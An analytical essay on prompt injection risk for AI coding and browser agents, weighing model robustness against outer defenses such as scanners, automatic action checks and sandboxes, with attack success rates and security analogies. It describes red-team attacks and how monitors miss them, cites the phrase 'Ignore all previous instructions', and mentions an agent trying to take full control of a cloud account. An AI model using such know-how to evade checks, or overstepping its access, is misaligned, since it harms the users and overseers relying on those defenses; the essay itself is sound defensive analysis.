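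Auto mode also encourages people to use agents more. Among customers on team and enterprise plans, those who had adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. This extra use could offset some of the safety gain, a form of risk compensation. If harm per session fell from 6.3 to 2.4 in relative terms and agents did 25% more work, the extra work would offset about 15% of the gain. Use would have to grow to 2.6 times its original level to cancel the gain completely. This calculation assumes that the flagged sessions accurately measure harm, so it mainly shows that greater use alone is unlikely to cancel a gain of this size.

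### Tests by outsiders

The best evidence for relying on the model itself is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The average attack success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Built-in robustness therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, so outer defenses had almost nothing left to block. Outer defenses mattered much more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed 19.03% of the injected instructions in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83%, about 31% as many, with Auto-review on. A builder who read only these results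 could reasonably conclude that manual approval adds little protection against prompt injection for Claude.

However, the testers had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who worked directly on the newer models in the test might do better. The number of scenarios was also small. Since successes cluster by scenario, it is safer to count the 72 scenarios than the 720 attempts. Even with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, the models could still be vulnerable in as many as 4% of similar ones (at the 95% confidence level).

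The automatic check did worse when other outsiders tested it more directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond familiar examples. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

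Earlier, in March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted by mistake during employees' real work, with no attacker involved. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterward, and mistakes that nobody noticed may also be harder for a check to detect.

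Independent researchers have since found a larger gap. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the automatic checks in three coding products approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded a request's limits when the request did not state them (13 of 24 in Claude Code). The checks approved far fewer of these actions when the request stated its limits.

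### Compared with what?

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable standard for a default, since most users are close to average. Willison, who had doubts about the prompt injection results, said he "absolutely" accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial.

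But a builder has other choices, and none of Anthropic's results compare auto mode with a sandbox. Later that month, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote about the normalization of deviance in AI, reported that he had defeated the check, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Both men recommend running agents in sandboxes.

In March, Anthropic objected that sandboxes are safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation. Effort also counts against permission prompts, but it is a weaker objection to sandboxes. A sandbox takes work mostly when a developer sets it up or changes what the agent can do, while prompts take work all day. A sandbox also works equally well in the first hour and the tenth, and it limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes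 as well as from attacks. Someone who accepts Herley's reasoning could give up approvals and put some of the time saved into a sandbox.

The same reasoning supports keeping human review where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic wrote in August that for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself." People who no longer answer a hundred routine prompts may have more attention for the few that matter. Some evidence suggests that users think harder about larger decisions, as they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

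Some developers may not take that advice. Wu and colleagues looked separately at developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did.

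## The view that every layer must be kept, and the security history behind it

A builder can't decide whether an outer defense is worth having without knowing how often the model will fail. Some safety and security engineers think nobody can know this well enough to act on it. Tests count only the failures that testers thought to look for, and serious accidents often come from failures they didn't anticipate. These engineers would therefore keep an outer defense no matter how well the model does on tests. The nuclear industry has the most developed version of this rule.

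### Five levels in a reactor

The classic statement of this view is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by a group of its expert advisers. Early reactor designers relied on three levels of defense: cautious design, control systems that correct small problems, and emergency equipment that stops an incident from becoming a severe accident. After the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the industry put more effort into managing severe accidents and protecting the public. It now counts five levels, and if one fails, the next takes over. The table's equivalents for AI agents are rough analogies.

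| Level | Purpose in a reactor | Main means | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Training the model to resist injections |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and monitoring systems | Content scanner, automatic action check |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency safety equipment | Sandbox, network limit |
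| 4 | Control severe accidents | Accident management | Stopping the agent and canceling its passwords |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Emergency response outside the plant | Warning customers, restoring data |

The IAEA's advisers wrote that having several elements of defense "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". All of them should normally be available while the reactor is producing power, though fewer may be enough at other times. A plant may not omit emergency plans on the grounds that its inner levels should be sufficient, and operators may not use accident management to excuse a flawed design. The US regulator, quoted in NEI Magazine, likewise says that safety should not be "wholly dependent on any single element".

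The advisers also gave a statistical reason for having several levels of defense, which applies almost unchanged to AI. Suppose a builder wants at most one attack in a million to do harm. With a single defense, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that target. Three independent defenses that each miss one attack in 100 would also meet it, and testers could support that miss rate with about 300 attempts against each defense without a failure. By comparison, Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 used 8,000 attempts.

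The benefit of combining defenses depends on their being independent, which is why the IAEA treats independence as a key requirement. A fire or flood can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it, so nuclear plants keep duplicate systems apart and use different designs for the same job. Suppose two AI defenses each miss one attack in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if a tenth of the attacks that beat one defense automatically beat the other, perhaps because both are language models and the same wording gets past them, about 11 in 10,000 get through. Independence will be harder for AI developers to achieve than it has been for reactor designers, because attackers, unlike floods, study the defenses and look for a way past all of them.

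### When the reactor itself gets safer

Makers of small modular reactors now make a claim similar to Boris Cherny's about Opus 5. These reactors contain less radioactive material than large ones and rely more on passive safety features, such as cooling that works without active equipment. The target for large new reactors is roughly one core damage event per 100,000 years of operation, and some makers claim that core damage is about ten times less likely than that in their designs.

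The advisers responded in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), which kept all five levels as the starting point but let designers argue for lighter measures at some of them. For example, if a reactor's core cannot melt, a designer might show through detailed analysis that the usual measures against melting do not apply. The same argument does not justify dropping the fifth level, which protects society rather than the plant and has to allow for mistakes in the analysis. The advisers wanted official guidance to make clear to designers that no level was optional. They also repeated an older warning that very small accident probabilities are hard to validate.

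A builder who followed this approach could use a lighter sandbox for a more robust model but would still need one. The protection needed would also depend on the hazard, just as the amount and type of radioactive material in a reactor affect how many lines of defense are necessary and how strong they should be. A hobbyist's coding agent on a spare laptop would need less protection than an agent that can change hospital records.

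### How layers wear out unnoticed

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial accidents, thought that having several layers of protection made faults harder to notice. He called this "the fallacy of the defence in depth philosophy" in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper for a 1989 conference in Tokyo. He wrote that people survive driving through Paris at rush hour because they see the effects of their mistakes immediately and can correct them. In a plant with several layers, one broken layer usually has no visible effect. The fault can remain for months while others build up, until one more causes an accident.

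Rasmussen concluded that finding hidden faults sooner would improve safety more than reducing their number. For example, a defense that breaks once every ten years on average is out of action about 0.03% of the time if somebody repairs it within a day, but about 5% of the time if nobody notices for six months. With two such defenses that fail independently, the longer delay raises the chance that both are down at a given moment from about one in 13 million to more than one in 500, even though neither breaks more often.

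In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen later explained why the faults accumulate. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs and managers press for cheaper ones, so both move toward the limit of safe operation. With several layers, nobody can see where that limit is, because it depends on what other people have done to the other layers. He wrote that where cost pressure dominates, the defenses are "likely to degenerate systematically through time".

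One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Earlier decisions had made the accident more likely. A shipyard had added equipment to the ship, the truck and passenger loads were higher than planned, and managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port where it had to dock differently. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and companies, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently. Rasmussen thought that when earlier decisions have prepared an accident in this way, preventing the final mistake will probably only delay it until something else triggers it.

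A builder's defenses could weaken in the same way. In March, a developer who is late with a release lets the agent connect to any address. In June, an administrator gives the sandbox access to a shared drive, and in September, a team leader turns off approvals. Each assumes the other protections still work, and because the model ignores the injections it encounters, nothing goes wrong.

A more robust model would make damage to the outer defenses harder to notice. At the imaginary company described earlier, those defenses blocked 40 attacks a year with the old model and would block only 8 with the new one. If somebody accidentally broke the network limit, the resulting drop in blocked attacks would be smaller, so the security team would be less likely to notice it.

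None of this requires anyone to believe a claim about robustness. Rasmussen's evidence has a weakness, though, because he drew heavily on investigations of major accidents, which show little about how many organizations repaired their worn-out defenses in time.

He did not recommend fewer layers. He wanted people to see how close they were to the limit, and suggested a safety index to warn managers when somebody had breached a condition for safe operation. He expected that without such indicators, companies would cut safety programs first when money was short, because a successful program produces no visible results.

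### Open networks behind a firewall

Computer security has its own history of relying on one layer. As companies went online in the 1990s, they put a firewall between their internal networks and the internet to block unwanted traffic. Computers inside often trusted one another simply because they were on the same network. Bill Cheswick, who designed an early internet gateway at Bell Labs, had described this kind of arrangement in 1990 as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

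In June 2017, the NotPetya attack spread through such a network at the shipping company Maersk. Andy Greenberg reconstructed the attack for Wired in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). The attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which Maersk used at an office in Odessa. The firewall offered little protection against an update from a trusted supplier, and Maersk had few internal barriers to stop the software from spreading around the world. The company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

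Maersk also had about 150 servers that controlled logins and backed one another up. The servers had almost no independence from one another, so the attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

Maersk's security staff had warned about the missing barriers, and the company had approved a budget for improvements. But senior IT managers, whose bonuses did not depend on the work, never completed it. This was closer to neglect than to risk compensation, since overconfidence in the firewall doesn't seem to have been the main reason the barriers were missing.

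Google had begun to fix a similar weakness after intruders stole intellectual property from its network in 2009. Over several years, it moved its internal applications to a system that checks both the user and the device, wherever a request comes from. NIST described the general approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). A company should assume that an attacker is already inside its network, so it should not trust users just because they are on the network, and permission to use one system should not extend to the next. In January 2022, the White House gave US federal agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a set of zero-trust goals. The work takes years because an organization has to identify its devices, users and applications and decide who needs access to what.

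An agent that relies only on its model to resist prompt injection is like a company that relies only on its firewall. An attacker whose injection gets past the model can use every file, password and connection the agent has. A zero-trust design would give the agent only the access it needs for the current task, which would limit the damage even if the builder had not foreseen how the attacker would get in.

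### Browsers before and after Spectre

A web browser runs code from many sites and has to stop each site from reading the others' data. Until 2018, the major browsers did this mainly with checks in their own software. Chrome already divided its work among several processes, which are running programs with separate areas of memory. But a page often shared a process with advertisements or videos from other sites, because giving every site its own process would have used more memory and required rebuilding much of the browser.

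In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Hostile code on a web page could time its reads of certain items to work out other data in the same process, such as a password for another site.

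The browser's checks could work as intended while this happened. Testing them more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem, because it was in the hardware underneath. People who want to keep every layer worry about this kind of failure. Tests of prompt injection could similarly miss a new kind of trick.

Browser makers first responded by making browser clocks less precise, so hostile code could not measure time as accurately. By July 2018 Google had given each site its own process for nearly all desktop users of Chrome, which increased memory use by 10% to 13%. Its engineers could do this within months because they had already spent years on the project, which they had started to contain attacks that exploit ordinary browser bugs. Mozilla began its own project later and did not start releasing the protection to Firefox users generally until late 2021. On Android phones, which have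 less memory, Google initially isolated only sites where people enter passwords, and only on phones with enough memory.

The browser's separate processes use a tenth more memory, but they protect against Spectre and also limit the damage from ordinary bugs, which criminals do exploit. A critic who considered only Spectre could say that the extra memory guards against a mostly theoretical attack. Researchers have shown that Spectre works, but there is little public evidence that criminals have used it against browsers.

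Nobody removed a layer in this case, since most users had never had separate processes for each site. Like Maersk's experience, the case shows the danger of relying on one defense, but it does not show whether people take more risks because they feel protected.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

An experiment with ordinary computer users comes closer to answering that question. In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) offered to pay people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to download an unexplained program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but the workers had no way to know that. The researchers raised the pay each week for five weeks, from one cent to a dollar.

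When the job paid one cent, 22% of the people who viewed it ran the program, and 43% did when it paid a dollar. In half of the downloads, the program asked for full control of the computer, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning. The warning had no measurable effect on whether people went ahead.

The program also listed what else was running on each of the 965 computers. The researchers found malware on 17.6% of the 766 computers with security software and on 11.6% of the 199 without it. They suggested that people with security software might take more risks because they "blindly trust the software to fully protect them", and they cited Peltzman's work on drivers.

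The comparison is weak evidence for risk compensation. The correlation was only 0.066, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers varied the pay but not the security software, and some people may have installed the software because their computers were already infected. The researchers acknowledged that some of what they counted as security software was probably malware in disguise. Everyone in the comparison had agreed to run the unknown program, so the comparison cannot show whether people with security software were more willing to run it.

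Workers who accepted the job at higher pay tended to have more up-to-date computers. Windows was current for 72.1% of those paid 50 cents and 67.5% of those paid a dollar, compared with an average of 54.3% at lower pay. The better-paid workers also rated such programs as more dangerous. Christin and colleagues thought some of these workers might have relied on their well-maintained computers for protection. A simpler explanation is that careful people want more money before they take a risk.

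On online forums, the workers told one another that the job was legitimate because the researchers paid on time and antivirus programs had not flagged the software. Antivirus programs generally recognize malware that somebody has already identified, so the lack of a warning about a new program was weak evidence that it was safe. Developers could likewise mistake a lack of alerts from a content scanner for evidence of safety.

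### Why a low attack rate may not settle the matter

The best-known official argument for keeping outer defenses against prompt injection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and users' text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

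A language model has no such separation, and training only makes it less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text. The NCSC therefore called the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It advised them to limit what a fooled model can do, using ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model's judgment. For example, a model should not have access to powerful tools while it reads email from outsiders. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

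The NCSC published this advice about seven months before Anthropic released Opus 5. Like OpenAI in its warning that same month, the NCSC says no one can have a guarantee, so a very low attack success rate does not refute it. But a builder can't decide from this argument alone whether such a rate justifies giving up a particular defense.

Earlier in 2025, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar comparison with memory corruption, in which attackers exploit a bug to overwrite part of a program's memory and often take control of the computer. Despite decades of work to protect languages such as C from these attacks, memory errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting solutions are to use a language that prevents the errors or to prove mathematically that the code has none. The researchers argued that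 safety training resembles the attempts to protect C, because developers add it to a finished model and cannot cover every possible input. As an example, they noted that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" had worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defenses. Recent test results make this prediction look too pessimistic, at least for attackers with limited time and skill. They preferred to solve the problem with a better-designed model, so their argument supports outer defenses mainly as protection until such a model exists.

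In *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, objects to relying on the model even if its training works well. The title refers to the belief that a system is safe because its makers have given a "conscience" to its most visible part. A model can refuse a harmful request that it recognizes, but it has only the text it receives, so it cannot independently check what a company is using it for or what other software will do with its output.

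Singhal adds that important decisions in most institutions pass through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. All copies of a model have the same flaws, so a weakness in its training affects every product that uses it "unless something downstream catches it". For prompt injection, this is a strong argument for outer defenses that differ from one company to another. A trick that fools the model may work on thousands of companies' agents, but the damage will vary with what each company lets its agent access.

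The paper is mainly about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work. The warning about false assurance is plausible, but Singhal offers no data on whether builders who feel assured remove other defenses.

### What extra layers cost

The case against keeping every layer begins with Herley's argument that a precaution can cause more loss than it prevents. Schneier (2009) agreed in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*. People also learn to ignore some layers. As far as Herley could determine, every warning that users saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms will probably dismiss a real one, so a defense that produces many false alarms may add little protection even though a company still lists it as a safeguard.

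Additional layers can cause accidents too. Singhal, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on complex technology, notes that each new safeguard makes a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protective software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed procedures, although nobody had attacked them. NIST warned of a similar weakness in zero-trust designs, where an attacker who gained control of the component that grants access could approve any request.

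If developers relax when a model becomes more robust, a good sandbox may also give them false confidence, and they may put less effort into choosing a robust model or checking what is inside the sandbox. Anyone who cites risk compensation as a reason to keep every layer has to accept that each layer may make developers careless about the others.

These objections count more against permission prompts than against a sandbox or network limit, especially one the builder tests regularly. Uncertainty about the model is a good reason to keep the sandbox, but it would also be a reason to put a second sandbox around the first, and then a third. To know when to stop, a builder needs at least a rough estimate of how much risk each layer removes.

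## When removing a layer raises total risk

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its models with and without some outer defenses. Builders can use these figures to estimate roughly how much risk those defenses remove, and to check whether a more robust model makes up for dropping one.

### The break-even rule

Let *a*₀ be the share of attacks that beat the old model when no outer defense is running, and let *q* be the pass-through rate of the defense that the builder uses. With that defense on, *a*₀ × *q* of all attacks do harm. Suppose the builder then upgrades to a model that follows a share *a*₁ of attacks, and drops the defense on the same day. Every attack that beats the new model now does harm, so total risk rises if

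*a*₁ > *a*₀ × *q*

If a defense stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the model, removing it raises total risk unless the new model is at least ten times as robust as the old one. When the imaginary company from earlier sections dropped every defense, its total risk stayed the same, because 5% × 20% is 1%, which is also its new model's rate.

Builders may also use the new model more, or trust it with more. If the agent meets *g* times as many attacks as before, and each success does *h* times as much damage, risk rises when

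*a*₁ × *g* × *h* > *a*₀ × *q*

Dropping a sandbox will usually raise *h*, because an attacker who fools the agent can then reach more files.

A builder who stays below break-even is safer than before the upgrade, but may still be much less safe than if they had kept the old defense alongside the new model. The offset share measures that loss. The rule also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. If the removed defense also caught the agent's own mistakes, as auto mode did when Claude tried to take full control of a cloud account, the builder has to count those mistakes too.

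### Browser and coding agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the July 2026 figures needed to do this calculation for an upgrade from its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figures below are for models with "thinking" on, meaning they reason in writing before they act.

In the browser test, professional attackers had 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments. With no safeguards, they succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, a reduction by a factor of 8.5. But auto mode cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, letting through only about one in 400 of the attacks that beat the model alone. A developer who upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and dropped auto mode would therefore face about 46 times as many successful attacks as before.

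In the coding test, a content scanner was the only outer defense. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, letting through about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without the scanner, the rate against Opus 5 was 0.56%, well below the break-even rate of 2.09%. With the scanner, it would have been 0.18%. Upgrading to Opus 5 and keeping the scanner would therefore reduce the rate by 1.91 percentage points, and a builder who drops the scanner loses 0.38 points of that reduction, or about 20%.

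Anthropic ran a third test on agents that operate a computer through its screen, again with the scanner as the only outer defense.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 with the defense | Opus 5 without it | Opus 5 with it | Successful attacks after dropping it | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (auto mode) | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% | 46 times as many | about 4,600% |
| Coding (scanner) | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 73% fewer | 20% |
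| Computer use (scanner) | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 89% fewer | 6% |

The results differ so much partly because the defenses differ. Auto mode combines the scanner with an automatic check on the agent's actions, and together they stopped nearly every attack. A builder's outer defense is harder to replace by improving the model when that defense is more effective.

The coding builder can expand without exceeding its old level of risk as long as the number of attacks, multiplied by the damage from each successful one, grows less than 3.7 times. Doubling both would cancel the gain, because the product would be four times as large.

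The 46-fold increase applies to someone who builds a browser agent with no protection except the model. Claude Cowork users can't be in that position because Anthropic always runs the scanner, even when auto mode is off. If the scanner lets through about a third of the attacks that beat Opus 5, as it did in the coding test, a Cowork user who switched off auto mode would face an attack success rate of about 1.2%, which is still about 15 times the old rate.

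### One success in 1,290 attempts

The 0.08% rate comes from a single success in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.002% to 0.43%, so dropping auto mode could multiply successful attacks by anywhere from 9 to 1,900. The estimate of 46 is therefore very imprecise, but it is fairly certain that successful attacks would increase.

Successful attacks cluster within scenarios, so counting broken scenarios is safer than counting individual successes. Attackers broke 1 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 with auto mode and 11 against Opus 5 with no safeguards. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

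The choice of defense matters as much as the sampling error. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gave an attack success rate of 0.5% in the same browser test with Anthropic's safeguards at the time. A builder who moved from that setup to an unguarded Opus 5 would face an attack success rate about 7 times as high. Builders therefore need the pass-through rate of the defense they run, which may be neither of the two compared here.

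The coding result looks less secure when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Opus 5 without the scanner was nearly four times as safe per attempt as Opus 4.8 with it, but there was almost no difference per scenario. With 200 tries at each scenario, the attacker broke 13 of 40 against Opus 5 without the scanner and 15 of 40 against Opus 4.8 with it. Keeping the scanner on Opus 5 would have reduced the 13 to 4. Dropping it therefore gives back 9 of the 11 scenarios gained, or 82%, compared with 20% when counted by attempt.

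The right measure depends on the attacker. Someone who hides text on a public web page for passing agents to read gets roughly one try at each agent, so the rate per attempt is the better guide. A criminal who wants one company's files and can email its agent every day is closer to the attacker with 200 tries. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and that real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack.

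### The September retest

The coding result reversed two months later. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a new success rate for Opus 5 of 2.68% without the scanner, in 27 of 40 scenarios, and 0.39% with it. Since 2.68% is above the break-even rate of 2.09%, a builder who dropped the scanner because of the July figures would seem to be worse off than before the upgrade. The offset share would be about 135%.

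The attacker probably hadn't improved, because Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same result in both months, 0.31% and then 0.3%. But Anthropic had started running the tests with its misuse classifiers on. These filters detect requests about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and none of those meant for Sonnet 5. If attacks on that share succeeded at Opus 4.8's usual rate of 7.03%, they alone would produce an overall success rate of 4%, more than enough to explain the increase.

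The July figure therefore describes Opus 5, while the September figure describes what a builder may get when asking for Opus 5. Most ordinary coding requests may never reach the older model, but this calculation depends on requests that contain an attack, and those are probably more likely than most to look like hacking.

The same effect is stronger with Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and no attack worked in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 may have been easier cases, since the classifier had let them through. Still, a filter meant to stop people from using the model for hacking seems to have made these attacks more likely to succeed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

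On another external test, handing requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model made almost no difference. Attackers succeeded in 0.06% of the runs the older model answered and 0.07% of the runs Fable 5.1 answered.

The September browser results agreed with those from July. In a revised set of 110 environments, attackers succeeded in 2.09% of attempts against the unguarded Opus 5 and in none with auto mode on. One attack got through auto mode when the agent was running on Fable 5, but only after Opus 4.8 had taken over.

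### When the newer model is weaker

Opus 5 compares so well with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, partly because Opus 4.8 was weak. Anthropic found in May that attackers could fool Opus 4.8 more easily than Opus 4.7 in two of the three settings.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% | 0.43% | 7.03% | 2.09% |
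| Computer use | 0.46% | 0.61% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Browser | 40.0% | 4.2% | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Anthropic wrote in its summary that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. That is true of the browser test, where Opus 4.8 was better anyway. With safeguards on, attackers still succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against the other model in coding, and about eight times as often in computer use. Anthropic considered the coding result a slight regression and thought Opus 4.8 struck a better balance because it was less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack.

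If a builder had gone without a scanner because Opus 4.7's 2.34% attack success rate in coding seemed low enough, a routine upgrade would have tripled the number of successful attacks. For a builder of a computer-use agent, the same upgrade would have multiplied them by 15. Neither builder would have removed anything at the time of the upgrade, so neither would have had an obvious reason to check.

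The verdict on Opus 5 can also depend on which model a builder is upgrading from. A builder who skipped Opus 4.8 would compare Opus 5 without safeguards, at 0.56% in coding, with Opus 4.7 with safeguards, at 0.43%. These rates equal about 45 and 34 successes in 8,000 attempts, too small a difference to be conclusive when successes cluster. Dropping the scanner leaves this builder no safer than before, although the model itself has improved fourfold.

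Some models are robust in one setting and weak in another. In July, Claude Mythos 5 was second only to Opus 5 in robustness on Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.6% of the time. But in the browser test, attackers beat the unguarded Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Sonnet 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 5.9%, more than twice that of Mythos 5, but in the browser it was the most robust of the models Anthropic compared, at 0.93%.

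Developers also switch between companies' models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 43.9% of the time, about 22 times the rate for Opus 5, even though the tests of other companies' models may have included extra safeguards. A developer who had dropped a defense because of Opus 5's results would have to restore it before switching to Luna.

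In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model and that Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. After the September results, a builder who upgrades to Fable 5.2 should use attack rates measured on that version, with its filters on and in the setting where the agent will work. Results for the underlying model could overstate or understate the risk.

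### Tests that wear out

Models eventually stop failing any fixed test. Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming, an external benchmark, because Claude models had scored perfectly or nearly so for several releases. Its attacks and scenarios dated from earlier models and had become easy.

A near-perfect score on an old test can be misleading. Attacks on Opus 4.8 also had a success rate near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test. Professional attackers then looked for new attacks on more complicated websites, and Anthropic reported that the same model failed against those 31.5% of the time. A builder who had used the old result in the break-even rule would have concluded that auto mode was hardly worth having.

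Similarly, in coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, at first found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models, which produced the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. By September it had trained another version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without the scanner and 18.21% with it. In both cases, it succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

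Anthropic describes this attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have its advantages, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. There is no result for Opus 4.8 against it, so nobody can redo the July comparison with this attacker. For someone already using Opus 5, dropping the scanner would make the attacker succeed five times as often.

An adaptive attacker studies a defense and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites in all three of these system cards, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses for language models. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

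Attackers in Anthropic's tests often developed their attacks on a different model from the one being tested. The first coding attacker practiced on earlier Claude models, and the professionals developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7. An attack tuned to an old model may fail on a new one just because the two models differ, which makes the new model look more robust than it is.

Public competitions have the same difficulty. Gray Swan's benchmark builds on one that Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many models. Between July and September it added 9 scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the chance of successfully attacking Opus 5 within 15 tries rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

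In the September results, Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This is a fair way to compare companies, but a developer wants to know how well a model resists attacks aimed at it specifically. Anthropic had arranged such a test in May, when expert attackers competed for prizes for a week against Opus 4.8 and several other models without being told which was which. A similar test for Opus 5 was still being prepared when the model was released.

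Test attackers have advantages that most criminals lack, such as hundreds of tries at a scenario they have practiced on. The break-even rule gives the same answer for weaker attackers if their success rates are lower by the same factor against every combination of model and defense, because the factor cancels. But there is no reason to expect the factor to be the same everywhere. For example, switching to the stronger coding attacker multiplied the success rate by about 34 for the unguarded Opus 5 and by about 65 for Sonnet 5.

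### Defenses that miss the same attacks

An attack on auto mode has to get past both the scanner and the action check. Anthropic says it must defeat them independently because they work at different points, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. For example, a message that reads exactly like an ordinary request from a colleague might get past the scanner and also lead to an action that looks harmless.

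This is hard to check because the published figures don't separate the two parts. But Anthropic's September coding results allow a comparison between the scanner and the models.

| Model | Earlier attacker, without and with scanner | Pass-through rate | Stronger attacker, without and with scanner | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 22% | 56.87%, 12.80% | 23% |
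| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 2.42% | 25% | 86.87%, 34.09% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 0.39% | 15% | 90.93%, 18.21% | 20% |
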